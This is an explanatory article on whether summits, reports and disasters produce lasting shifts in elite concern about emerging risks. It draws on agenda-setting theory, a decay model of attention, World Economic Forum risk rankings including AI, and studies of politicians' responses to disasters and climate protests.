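# Do summits, commemorative days and landmark reports lastingly change how seriously leaders take emerging risks?

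## What is a focal event, and what would a lasting shift in elite concern look like?

A focal event is any event, planned or not, that concentrates attention on one issue for a short time. Examples include climate summits, Earth Day, the launch of a major scientific report, a reactor accident and the first weeks of an epidemic. Governments, the United Nations and campaign groups stage some of these events, hoping that leaders will take a new or growing danger as seriously as familiar ones. They have done so for pollution, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, and since 2023 for artificial intelligence (AI).

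Organisers and sceptics disagree about whether this works. Organisers tend to credit a summit with changing policy, and they can often point to an agency or a fund that followed it, while sceptics see a week of headlines. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows described a media cycle in which reporters discover a danger, exaggerate it, give space to the doubters and then drop the subject. She had seen this happen twice with the environment, although she also thought the excitement after the first Earth Day, in 1970, had lasted almost a decade. Much of the disagreement is about what should count as an effect. Both sides can be right about the same event, since the headlines may stop while an agency founded that month keeps working.

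Elites are the people whose decisions shape policy on a risk: heads of government, ministers, legislators, senior officials, company leaders and leading scientists. Elite concern is how serious they judge the risk to be. Researchers cannot observe that judgement directly, so they infer it from what elites say, where they rank the risk among others and what they spend on it. These signs can conflict, as they do for the general public. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, reviewed a decade of American opinion polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked for the biggest problems. Support for environmental protection had nevertheless lasted, so a researcher who looked only at the biggest-problem question would have wrongly reported a collapse of concern.

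### How a summit differs from a disaster

Political scientists have a narrower term, the focusing event. John Kingdon coined it in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* for the push that gets officials to notice a problem when statistics alone have not. For Kingdon, this could be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, tightened the definition in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists his criteria. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

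A summit fails at least three of these tests. It is not sudden, because the host announces it months ahead. Officials know of it long before the public does, since they negotiate its text. It also does not harm a particular town or group. A summit is rare if it is the first of its kind, but not if it is held every year. It partly meets the test of future harm, and a landmark report meets it better because the report may contain the evidence that a danger exists. Even then, the harms of a global risk seldom fall on one definable community.

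Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, goes further, with a definition that excludes staged events (focal events that someone plans in advance). He writes that policy scholars mostly use "focusing event" to mean one that is unexpected and beyond the control of the main actors, who cannot gain an advantage by planning it. He gives a protest rally as an example of an event that does not qualify. The condition matters politically because people who would rather keep an issue among specialists can spend the months before a summit weakening the draft, whereas an oil spill brings the issue to wide notice without warning.

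An event can attract attention without meeting these criteria. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not meet them, because experts had expected a pandemic, it did not arrive suddenly, and it was not confined to one region. Yet it profoundly affected the agendas of the US Congress and the national media (an agenda is the short list of issues that people are attending to). Other scholars use the term "focusing event" more loosely. A 2026 article, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, calls the pandemic a prime example.

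Kingdon's wider definition can include summits, either as symbols or as personal experiences of the leaders who attend. But he thought symbols mostly reinforce something already under way, and Birkland would drop both categories because neither has a clear time and place. If Kingdon was right about symbols, a summit should have the most effect where concern is already rising, which is also where its effect is hardest to separate from other causes.

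Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention one will command until its effects appear. He looks for those effects in the two years afterwards, and now stresses that there may be none. An event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it does not create new policy by itself. Studying only famous events therefore favours the conclusion that events matter, because they were chosen partly for the attention they drew.

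### Three theories of what follows the peak

The best-known account of fading attention comes from the economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. He argued that American public interest in most domestic problems passes through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists, and some experts may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
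2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, usually after dramatic events. People are frightened and also confident that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People then realise the cost. A solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices, often because the problem arises from arrangements that benefit millions. Cars cause smog, and their owners want to keep driving.
4. Interest declines gradually. Some people are discouraged, some push the subject out of mind because it threatens them, and some are bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
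5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs's fifth stage differs from his first because any new institutions, programmes and policies that government created while interest was high "almost always persist", he wrote, and often have some effect after the public has moved on. He also expected a problem that had been through the cycle to receive more attention on average than one the public had never discovered. DeLeo and colleagues contrast him with Birkland, who holds that an event can bring long-term institutional change, but the two are closer on this point than the contrast suggests.

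Downs did not say clearly at what point in the cycle government acts. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, point out that the timing matters a great deal. If people recognise the cost of solving a problem before government passes a law, their enthusiasm may fade without result, but if the law comes first, it has already created agencies and programmes that remain after interest fades. They also note that Downs relied on his own perception of the environmental issue, not on measurements.

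Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to lack (or to have lost) any intrinsic excitement. Many emerging risks look like extreme cases. Few people have suffered from them yet, the activity behind them may be very profitable, and there is little to film. By Downs's reasoning, a burst of alarm about these risks should be the hardest to sustain.

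Kingdon started from the difficulty that leaders' attention moves quickly from issue to issue, while workable proposals take years to develop. He described three more or less independent streams: conditions that officials have come to see as problems, proposals that specialists are refining, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, compares it to a space launch, which controllers abort unless every condition is right. A proposal started after the window opens comes too late. Attention can therefore rise and fall without changing policy much.

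Under this theory, a staged event may have an advantage over a disaster, because the host of a summit knows the date in advance and can have a draft treaty or a plan for a new agency ready. But the host cannot arrange for political conditions to be favorable on that date.

Later scholars have divided the window in two. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews a 2015 model by Herweg and colleagues in which the first window produces a proposal and politicians adopt or reject it in the second. In Øvald's 2024 revision, the first window produces only a commitment, which different people must then bargain into policy. A summit declaration looks very much like Øvald's commitment, and the leader who signs it may not be the person who has to find the votes or the money.

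Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, named after a model of evolution, tries to explain why most policies hardly change for years while a few change enormously. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts from the limits of attention. Presidents and legislatures can take up only a few issues at a time, so governments leave each of the thousands of others to a small community of specialists. An interest that dominates such a community holds a "policy monopoly", which depends on an institution in charge and a favourable public image of the policy. Pressure for change mostly meets resistance and fades. Occasionally the image changes, as it did when Americans began to associate civilian nuclear power with danger instead of progress. Outsiders then demand a say, each change encourages others, and policy can change a lot in a short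 time.

Their example is crime in the United States. In the late 1960s, press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then stopped moving together and the subject returned to specialists, but by then policy had changed. In general, they argue, institutions that reformers create during a burst of attention remain after the public loses interest, and policy settles at a new level.

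The theory supports summits less than this may suggest. An issue must reach the agenda before a large change can happen, but opponents often weaken reforms when decisions are made. Cairney also warns in *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) that a sudden, large change need not have a single event behind it. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues compare the process to a sandpile, on which grains fall steadily until one sets off a landslide. Similarly, a summit that precedes a major reform may have triggered it and got the credit, even though most of the cause had built up earlier.

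All three theories predict that attention will fade, but they differ on what determines whether it leaves a lasting change. In Downs's account, as Peters and Hogwood read it, much depends on whether government acted before the public realized what solving the problem would cost. For Kingdon, it depends on whether a proposal was ready, and for Baumgartner and Jones, on whether new people and organizations took over part of the authority for the issue.

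### A ladder of outcomes

An attention spike is a rise in attention that decays back to its earlier level. A lasting shift is a change in concern or policy that remains after the spike has decayed. Part of that shift may be an institutional legacy, meaning bodies, laws, budgets or reporting duties that date from the period of high attention and outlast it. An event may produce one kind of change without another, so we can arrange the possible outcomes as a ladder, roughly from easiest to hardest to achieve.

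| Outcome | Signs of a rise | Signs that it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Media attention | More stories about the risk | Coverage stays above its old level after the event |
| Public concern | More people name the risk, or rate it as serious, in polls | Later polls with the same question give similar answers |
| What elites say | Speeches, parliamentary questions, non-binding declarations | Leaders raise the risk when no event obliges them to |
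| What elites formally decide | Laws, treaties, new agencies, reporting duties | The decision survives a change of government |
| What elites fund and enforce | Budgets, staff, inspections, penalties | Money and enforcement continue once the headlines have stopped |

An issue that reaches one stage does not necessarily reach the next. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings in the United States get heavy news coverage and reach the political agenda but do not often change policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own version of the problem. Public concern also leads to elite attention only in some cases. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI influenced the congressional agenda when people discussed the economy but not when they discussed ethics.

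Change also becomes more abrupt on the higher rungs, such as laws and budgets. In *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic describe a comparison of 15 American data sets, ranging from stock market returns and election results to congressional hearings, laws and budgets. Every series changed in bursts, and the bursts were more extreme where collective action was harder. We should therefore expect most events to leave budgets and laws almost unchanged and a few to be followed by a jump. If neither changes for a year or two after an event, that is weak evidence that the event failed.

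The order is not strict. Officials sometimes act on a risk that the public has never heard of, and a summit starts on the third rung because it consists of leaders' speeches. When a prime minister calls a danger grave at a summit, that speech is part of the event, so only what the same prime minister says in an ordinary month can count as an effect.

A new law needs similar care, because many of the laws that legislators pass after a disaster send more money to existing programmes without any assessment of whether those programmes work, as DeLeo and colleagues note. Even when an institution survives, it can reach one of the last two rungs without the other. Downs's example of persistence was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government founded for its "War on Poverty". In 1972 the office still existed after poverty had faded as a public issue, and many of its programmes had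 done well, but Downs judged its funding far too low to reduce poverty decisively. Congress replaced the office with a successor in 1975 and closed the successor in 1981. Head Start, a preschool programme that began at the office, had moved to another department and outlived both.

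## How can a lasting shift be told from a temporary spike?

Suppose a researcher counts how many times a week a newspaper or a parliament mentions some risk. After an event the count jumps and then falls, and the question is where it stops falling. A simple formula separates that final level from the jump:

A(t) = B + L + S × 2^(−t/h)

A(t) is attention t weeks after the event, measured in mentions per week. B is the baseline before the event, and L is the lasting shift. S is the size of the temporary part in the week of the event, and h is its half-life, the time it takes to fall by half. Half of S is left after one half-life and a quarter after two, and eventually only B + L remains. If L is zero, the event produced only a temporary spike.

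In an invented example, a topic gets 10 mentions a week until an event adds a lasting 2 and a temporary 30, and the temporary part halves every two weeks. The average over weeks 0 to 7 is about 24, which is 140% above the old baseline, but the lasting shift is only 20%. By week 12 the count is about 12.5, almost back to normal.

Early counts are also very weak evidence of whether there is a lasting shift. The table compares this event with another invented one, which has a temporary part of 32 with a half-life of two and a half weeks, and no lasting shift.

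| Week | Mentions, lasting shift of 2 | Mentions, no lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 27.0 | 28.4 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 20.6 |
| 7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| 12 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 10.1 |

For the first eight weeks the two never differ by more than 1.4 mentions, which is well within ordinary variation. Even if mentions arrive independently, a weekly count that averages 10 will typically vary by about 3 in either direction. To detect a shift of 2, a researcher would therefore need roughly 22 weeks of counts from before the event and 22 from after the spike has gone. The shift would then be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. With real counts, it would take longer because news stories come in clusters.

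Yearly averages can also make a recurring spike look like a lasting shift. Suppose the event leaves no lasting shift but returns every year with the same temporary part of 30. Each spike adds about 102 mentions in total, or almost 2 a week when spread over the year. In annual figures, this looks the same as a lasting shift of 2, although attention is at its old level for most of the year and the gain would vanish if the organisers cancelled the event. Studies of annual summits and commemorative days therefore need weekly or monthly data.

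Real attention doesn't follow the formula exactly. Coverage of a planned event starts to rise before it opens, the baseline may be moving, and the decline may be quick at first and slow later. Researchers have to estimate the half-life from data, as in the German newspaper study described in the section on climate summits.

### Estimating the lasting part

The simplest design is an interrupted time series. Researchers record the same measure at regular intervals for a long period before and after the event. They fit a trend to the earlier observations and extend it past the event to estimate what would have happened without it. The gap between that trend and the actual figures is the estimated effect, which researchers usually split into a sudden change of level and a change of slope.

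The spike can distort the estimated change of level. With only the eight weeks from the first example, a researcher who modelled only a step would estimate it at 14 mentions, seven times the true lasting shift. Leaving out the first few months or adding a term for the decay solves this. A comparison series also helps a great deal, such as mentions of an unrelated risk in the same newspaper, or of the same risk in a country that took no part. If both series jump, the event is probably not the cause.

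When there are many events to study, researchers can use a distributed-lag regression. They model each week's attention as depending on whether an event took place that week, the week before and so on, with a separate coefficient for each delay. In the first example, the coefficients would be 32, 23 and 17 for the first three weeks and would then fall towards 2. The coefficients indicate a spike if they fall to zero and a lasting shift if they level off above it. Researchers do not have to assume that attention halves at a fixed rate.

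However, researchers have to choose the longest delay the regression includes. If they stop at eight weeks, they assume that no effect remains after that, so the regression cannot detect a lasting shift. They can also add coefficients for the weeks before the event. If these are well above zero, attention was already rising, although for a summit that may only mean that journalists were writing previews.

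Both designs rest on a guess about what would have happened without the event. A natural experiment can provide stronger evidence, because something unrelated to concern about the risk determines who experiences the event or how strongly. Economists have used the weather on the first Earth Day in this way. If chance alone decided which places had a large event, the event probably caused later differences between the places, provided that the chance factor did not affect the outcome in some other way.

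A disaster that strikes partway through a survey creates a different kind of natural experiment, because the people interviewed just before and just after it should be otherwise similar. Comparing their answers can give a good estimate of the short-term effect (S), but not of the lasting effect (L), because the interviews end within days or weeks.

Summits seldom allow either kind of comparison. Every government knows about the summit, and hosts do not choose guests at random, so no comparable group of countries misses it by chance. Most evidence about summits therefore comes from time series, which are open to several objections.

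### Reasons to doubt an apparent shift

Governments tend to convene a summit on a risk when they are already worried about it. If the baseline in the example had been climbing by one mention every ten weeks, it would have reached 12 by week 20 without any event, but in a before-and-after comparison the whole increase would have looked like the event's effect.

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) ranks AI sixth out of 34 global risks by severity over the next ten years. The Forum published the report in January 2024, two months after the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, but it collected the survey answers between 4 September and 9 October 2023, before the summit opened. The summit itself therefore did not cause the ranking, though the publication date could easily suggest that it did.

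Other events may also coincide with the one under study. The effect of an annual event is especially hard to separate from the effects of whatever else happens at that time each year. For example, the UN climate summit usually takes place in November, when some governments are also settling their budgets. Comparing with earlier Novembers does not help if those had summits too.

Researchers also study famous successes disproportionately. Suppose summits have no effect, and governments pass a major law on a given risk in one of every ten two-year periods. About five of every 50 summits would still be followed by a major law within two years. Those five would enter the textbooks, and a historian who studied them would find officials who sincerely remembered the summit as the turning point. Researchers can correct for this by listing every event of a given kind, including the forgotten ones,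 before looking at what followed.

The hardest problem is that public statements can overstate or understate private belief. A leader who hosts a summit has good reason to sound alarmed, while other leaders say less than they think. *Measuring climate mitigation policy content in text-as-data* (Geese, Sullivan-Thomsett and colleagues, 2024) cites interviews in which British members of Parliament (MPs) told the researcher Rebecca Willis that they often argued for climate policies by citing economic benefits, without mentioning climate change. A count of the words "climate change" would have missed these arguments, and it might have recorded a surge of concern if a summit had merely made the phrase safer to use.

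### What to count

Parliamentary speeches and questions are probably the best single source for the decay model, because parliaments produce them in most weeks of the year and archive them with names and dates. Geese and colleagues prefer them to party manifestos because parties write manifestos only for elections, partly to project an image, and because manifestos hide internal disagreements. The researchers used more than 400,000 written questions from the British House of Commons (2010 to 2019) and the German Bundestag (2013 to 2021).

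Deciding which questions are about the risk is difficult. A narrow search misses members who avoid the obvious words, while a broad one can pick up subjects such as the COVID-19 lockdowns, which cut emissions but were not climate policy. Geese and colleagues suggest also counting subjects that are closely tied to emissions in almost any country, such as renewable energy and carbon pricing, and being more careful with farming or waste. A study of change over time also needs search terms that keep the same meaning throughout. A count of "AI safety" would fall if politicians switched to "AI security", regardless of their views.

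Party press releases are as frequent as speeches and show what a party wants credit for. But they take little effort to produce, and press officers write many of them because journalists are asking about that day's news, so they are likely to capture a temporary rise in attention better than a lasting one. A count of all members of Congress who have ever voiced concern has a different flaw. It can never fall, so it cannot show that a rise was temporary.

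Summit conclusions are weaker evidence of a lasting shift than they look. Diplomats negotiate them line by line, so the text often records what the most reluctant government would accept. They also exist only when there is a summit, which leaves no baseline for comparison. Conclusions from a body that meets regularly on many subjects, such as the European Council of EU heads of government, are more useful because a risk can appear in them even when it is not the meeting's theme.

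Budgets are harder to fake than speeches, since money for one purpose is not available for another. But most governments budget once a year, so a decade yields only ten observations, too few to estimate a half-life of weeks for leaders' attention. The money may first appear a year or two after the decision, and ministries sometimes relabel old spending. Budgets are best for checking whether a shift in speeches had any consequences.

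Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly how serious they think a risk is, including people who never speak in public. But the results depend heavily on who answers and on the exact question.

### Three risks in the Global Risks surveys

The World Economic Forum has published a report on global risks every year since 2006. *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) surveyed elites in a broad sense and counted all answers equally. Of its 1,302 respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, 10% from international organisations and 10% (124 people) from government. The Forum recruits respondents through its own network, and the number of usable responses fell from 1,490 in the 2024 edition to 909 in the 2025 edition, so a change in the results may partly reflect a change in who replied.

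Both shapes from the decay model appear in the rankings. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) reviews twenty years of surveys and notes that asset bubbles ranked near the top as a long-term risk during and just after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, then fell sharply as the economy recovered. Extreme weather has been in the top six since 2014. That does not mean that an event in 2014 changed minds for good, since floods and heatwaves have given respondents new reasons for concern every year.

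Concern about infectious disease looks like a series of spikes. A chart in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) shows it ranked second by impact in 2015, after Ebola had killed thousands of people in West Africa, and outside the top five in each of the next five editions. The 2020 report, which the Forum prepared before COVID-19 spread around the world, ranks it tenth. fDi Intelligence reported that it led the list a year later. In 2021 the Forum also asked for the first time when each risk would become a critical threat, and its article *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021) places infectious disease within two years and weapons of mass destruction five to ten years away. By the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023), infectious disease had dropped to 20th over the next two years and 27th over the next ten.

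Weapons of mass destruction fell even more steeply, but the fall is probably misleading. They ranked first by impact from 2017 to 2019, second in 2020 and third in 2021, but only 21st and 28th in 2023. In between, Russia had invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats, which should have raised concern, so the change in the survey question is a better explanation. Respondents used to rate likelihood and impact separately, and in 2020 these weapons were not in the top ten by likelihood. Respondents now give a single score for "likely impact (severity)", and many presumably mark down a catastrophe they do not expect. The ranks from before and after the pandemic therefore measure different things, so they cannot show whether COVID-19 left concern about infectious disease higher or lower.

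The table gives two-year and ten-year ranks from three editions: the last before AI had its own entry, the first with that entry, and the latest.

| Risk | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 20th, 27th | 23rd, 19th | 27th, 22nd |
| Weapons of mass destruction (from 2024, biological, chemical or nuclear hazards) | 21st, 28th | 31st, 26th | 28th, 20th |
| AI (in 2023, part of "frontier technologies") | 32nd, 18th | 29th, 6th | 30th, 5th |
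| Number of risks on the list | 32 | 34 | 33 |

AI's rise to sixth place has at least two possible causes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the surveys for the 2023 and 2024 editions, and the Forum also separated AI from quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering for the 2024 edition. The technologies that stayed in the old category ranked 24th over ten years, which suggests that they had lowered the combined category's rank. The combined category had not always ranked low, since the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) lists "adverse tech advances" as eighth over ten years in 2022.

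Since the split, AI's long-term rank has hardly moved. It was sixth again in the 2025 edition and fifth in 2026, while its rank on the two-year horizon has stayed between 29th and 31st. AI summits in Seoul and Paris took place between these surveys. The pattern fits a lasting shift that came before the summits, which had no visible further effect. However, three surveys of changing groups of people are weak evidence, and a rank near the top has little room to rise. The Forum closed the 2026 survey on 22 September 2025, so the results don't reflect the New Delhi summit of February 2026 or the AI incidents later that year.

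Other changes to the list in 2024 moved ranks without anyone changing their mind. The World Economic Forum added seven risks and removed those that described failures of governance. The removed risks included the top two in the 2023 ten-year ranking, failure to mitigate climate change and failure to adapt to it. The Forum also replaced "use of weapons of mass destruction" with a category that, as it now defines it, covers accidents at laboratories, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. That category overlaps with infectious disease, whose definition includes the release of man-made pathogens.

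Even within one survey, a risk's rank can depend on the question. In the 2026 edition, AI ranks 30th by severity over two years but eighth when respondents choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Only 4% of respondents, about 50 people, chose AI, which was enough to place it eighth. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI's two-year rank may be low because respondents see harm from AI as distant or count it under other headings, such as misinformation and armed conflict.

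That one-year question has changed too. For 2024, respondents could pick up to five risks from a list of 20, and 12% picked a nuclear event and 9% a release of biological agents. For 2026, they could pick only one from a list of 33, and 1% picked the combined category of biological, chemical and nuclear hazards. The change in format would have caused most of that drop even if respondents had been just as worried as before.

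## Do politicians change what they talk about after disasters, crises and protests?

Politicians usually change what they talk about only a little, and not for long. Senior politicians never discuss most of the world's disasters, and when they do discuss one, they tend to talk about relief rather than the underlying risk. There are exceptions, and researchers have some idea of how they differ.

### Which crises reach Europe's leaders

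Alexandrova (2015), in *Upsetting the agenda*, used the conclusions of the European Council from 1975 to 2012 to find out which crises outside the EU the heads of government took up. She combined three databases into a list of 4,725 events that might have caught their attention. The list covers disasters that killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000, terrorist attacks that killed or injured at least 100, and all armed conflicts, with a separate entry for each year of fighting. It includes events that leaders ignored, which avoids the bias of studying only famous ones.

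The leaders discussed 97 of the 4,725 events, or about 2%. They discussed 7.2% of the conflicts and terrorist attacks but only 0.5% of the disasters, a category that includes industrial accidents. The low threshold for disasters exaggerates this gap, since a flood could qualify without killing anyone. But in a regression that adjusts for deaths, the odds of being discussed were still about ten times as high for violent events as for disasters. Among violent events, the odds were about seven times higher in neighbouring countries than elsewhere. The only disaster in a neighbouring country to reach the agenda was the 1986 explosion of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor.

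Higher death tolls only slightly raised the odds that the leaders would mention an event, by less than 1% per additional 1,000 deaths for a disaster and by about 4% for a violent event. The leaders issued a declaration on an earthquake in Iran in 1990, but their conclusions do not mention the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which killed more than 200,000 people. EU foreign ministers held an extraordinary meeting on Haiti, while the heads of government devoted their next summit to the Greek debt crisis. The leaders condemned the hostage-taking at a Moscow theatre in 2002 but did not mention the school siege at Beslan two years later.

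Haiti's bad luck fits a general pattern in the data, in which crises draw attention away from each other. When a year had 40 more events, about one standard deviation, each event's odds of being discussed were more than a third lower. Events in countries that often suffer crises were also less likely to be discussed.

Alexandrova explains the greater attention to violence by noting that leaders can try to deter human acts, or at least blame and punish someone, while they can mostly only reduce the damage from an earthquake. Nearby wars may also send refugees or attackers across the border. Self-interest had even more influence on how much space an event received than on whether it reached the agenda. Once an event was on the agenda, the death toll made no detectable difference to its space, but events in neighbouring countries got more, and events in large trading partners got very slightly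 more.

The conclusions also give a rough idea of how long crises stay on the agenda. They mention 102 outside crises a total of 239 times, so each one came up at more than two meetings on average. However, some of the repeat mentions are not evidence of a lasting effect because they concern wars that were still going on. The Syrian civil war, for example, was on the agenda of four summits in 2012.

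The study provides the least evidence about harms that do not kill people directly. The European Council discussed the 2008 financial crisis and the 2002 oil spill from the tanker *Prestige*, but Alexandrova had to leave both out because they were not in the databases.

### What parties say after extreme weather

Political parties can comment on a disaster within hours, without needing 27 governments to agree on the wording. In *Extreme Weather Events Do Not Increase Political Parties' Environmental Attention*, Stoetzer, Klüver and colleagues (2024) collected more than 260,000 press releases that 68 parties in nine European countries published between 2010 and 2020. They trained software to recognise which ones were about the environment. They studied storms, floods, wildfires and spells of extreme temperature that had killed people. Using a difference-in-differences design, they compared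 the change in parties' attention to the environment after an event with the change over the same period among parties that did not experience it.

Only Green parties paid more attention to the environment after these events, and their increase had gone a week later, a half-life of days in the decay model. Other parties did not respond, whether they were in government or in opposition, and the type of event made no difference.

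Valentim (2025), in *Do politicians pay more attention to climate change*, explains that parties discussed the disasters as matters of emergency relief and recovery. Laffan, Mallock and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Climate-Based Natural Disasters*, give the example of a deadly flood in Germany. From a month before the flood to a month after it, German parties put out 1,093 press releases, of which about 25 (2.3%) were about the environment. The Social Democrats argued that the flood damage called for more effort against climate change, but such statements were too rare to change the average.

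This is stronger evidence than most findings of no effect. Press releases take little effort to write, "the environment" is a broad category, and European voters had been hearing about climate change for decades, so if extreme weather made politicians talk about the underlying risk, the effect should have shown up here. But an average over many events can hide a strong response to one or two of them, the pattern punctuated equilibrium theory would predict.

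The researchers found no sign that parties made the connection months or years later. This is evidence against the explanation that parties hold back out of respect for the dead and to avoid seeming to exploit them. Valentim suggests two other reasons, which are harder to test. Politicians may underestimate how many voters support climate policy, and they may fear an argument about measures with immediate costs and distant benefits.

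Parliamentary speeches also shift towards relief. Carrara, Gambacciani and Pinto (2026), in *How party ideology and constituency risk shape MPs' speeches on climate change*, found that MPs from constituencies at higher risk spoke more about specific impacts and less about systemic responses. Deaths from climate-related events widened the difference between left and right. As local vulnerability rose, right-wing MPs called more for immediate compensation, while left-wing MPs divided their attention more evenly.

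Counting topics could also miss a change of tone. McLaren points out in *When Climate Change Hits Home* that a disaster might lead politicians to describe climate change as near and urgent without mentioning it more often.

### What MPs say after protests

Unlike a disaster, a protest comes with a demand, often from people whose votes the politician needs. In Britain, researchers tested whether MPs responded to school climate strikes in their own constituencies. The strikes, most of them on Fridays, followed Greta Thunberg's 2018 protest outside the Swedish parliament. The researchers counted the tweets and House of Commons speeches in which each of 553 MPs mentioned climate change on every day between the general elections of June 2017 and December 2019. They matched these counts to the dates and places of the strikes, and compared each MP with his or her own average and with other MPs in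 the same week.

On the day of a local strike and the day after it, the average MP sent about 0.11 more climate tweets a day than expected, or one extra tweet a day for every nine MPs. The increase was 0.21 on the day of the strike alone, and the estimate shrank as the researchers included later days. The increase is large relative to the 2019 average of about 0.06 climate tweets a day per MP, but tiny in absolute terms.

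The researchers found no effect on speeches. Because the Commons seldom sits on Fridays, they also checked the whole week after a strike and the next day Parliament sat, and again found no effect. They then examined two debates on environmental petitions in October 2019, which gave MPs an easy opportunity to speak on the subject. MPs whose constituencies had recent and repeated strikes seemed slightly more likely to take part, but the difference could have been due to chance.

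Yet MPs as a whole talked about climate change far more in 2019 than before. Their tweets about it rose from about 6 a day to 34, and their speeches from 1 a day to 3.6. In the week after Thunberg spoke at Parliament in April, MPs endorsed a motion to declare a climate emergency. The study does not show how much of this the strikes caused, because comparing MPs within the same week removes any change that affected all of them at once. If the movement persuaded MPs through the national news, those without a local strike would have responded too, and the estimate would not include that effect. The study therefore shows that a local protest adds little, but the movement as a whole may have had a large effect.

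Evidence from Germany also complicates the result for speeches. Researchers compared members of the Bundestag over the ten weeks between the first global climate strike, on 15 March 2019, and the second, on 24 May. Members whose districts had more strikes on the first day mentioned the movement more on Facebook and in debates, even after adjusting for how often they had mentioned it before. They also spoke more about environmental policy in debates. The longer window may have given them time to get a speaking slot. But the strikes were not randomly distributed, and members from districts with many strikes may have been growing more interested anyway. Since the study uses one total per member, it cannot show whether the increase was fading by May.

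Where a protest happens seems to matter for other subjects too. *Location matters*, a study of German politicians and protests about COVID-19, found that more protests brought more attention and that politicians responded most to protests in the state they represented. This suggests that they treat a protest partly as news about their own voters, which a summit in another country doesn't give them.

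Protests and disasters may also change who holds office. Laffan and colleagues report that the Greens' vote share rose by 2 to 2.5 percentage points in municipalities that had climate strikes, and by more where the strikes were repeated. Because Greens were the only parties whose attention rose after extreme weather, electing more of them could eventually matter more than persuading the politicians already in office. But disasters do not always bring in people who care about the risk. In Brazil, floods made younger and less educated candidates more likely to run for mayor, with no evidence that environmental views were the reason.

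### Why an oil spill broke a deadlock

These effects are weak, but a major law did follow the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued about an oil spill law for fourteen years, and in 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act. Birkland's *After Disaster* contrasts this with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which had less concrete results.

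One reason for the difference is that people could see the harm in Alaska. Television showed oil on beaches and dying seabirds, and nobody could deny the damage or that the ship had caused it. At Three Mile Island, little radiation escaped and there was almost nothing to see, so critics of nuclear power could call the accident a near-catastrophe while supporters replied that the safety systems had worked.

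Birkland also stresses organised groups, because somebody has to explain what an event means, bring a proposal and keep lobbying after media coverage fades. Environmental groups did this after the spill. But nuclear power had organised critics too, so organisation cannot be the whole explanation.

Nuclear power was also already a more polarised issue than oil spills. By 1979 Americans had been fighting for years over whether the country should have nuclear power at all, and each side could fit the accident into its existing argument. The deadlock over oil spills was narrower. Much of it concerned who should pay and whether federal law should override stricter state laws, and few politicians wanted to defend the status quo once the oil had reached the shore.

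Two cases cannot show which of these reasons mattered most, since the accidents differed in all these ways and others. For instance, Congress had fourteen years of draft legislation on oil spills, so Kingdon would emphasize that a solution was ready. The comparison also leaves out the spills that changed nothing.

Still, the contrast helps to explain the press releases. The harm from a flood is as visible as the harm from an oil spill, but its connection to emissions is harder to see. Anyone could see which ship had spilled the oil, and a law on tankers was an obvious response that cost most voters very little. After a flood, the obvious response is to rescue people and rebuild their houses. Visible harm probably changes what politicians say about a risk only when the harm is also clearly linked to a particular policy.

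### Is speech a poor guide to concern?

Disasters may worry politicians even if they don't say so, and that worry might show up in their decisions. Rowan (2022), in *Extreme weather and climate policy*, examined national, international and subnational climate policies between 1990 and 2018 and found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters led to reforms that cut emissions.

Severe disasters may even slow political action. Galanis et al. (2026) studied a series of windstorms that hit Western Europe in 1990. Public concern about the climate rose in the most exposed countries, but over the following decade those countries were slower than others to pass laws limiting emissions. They propose a model in which a severe disaster increases demand for climate action but reduces how much governments deliver. One series of storms is weak evidence for this model, because the most exposed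 countries may have differed from the rest in other ways.

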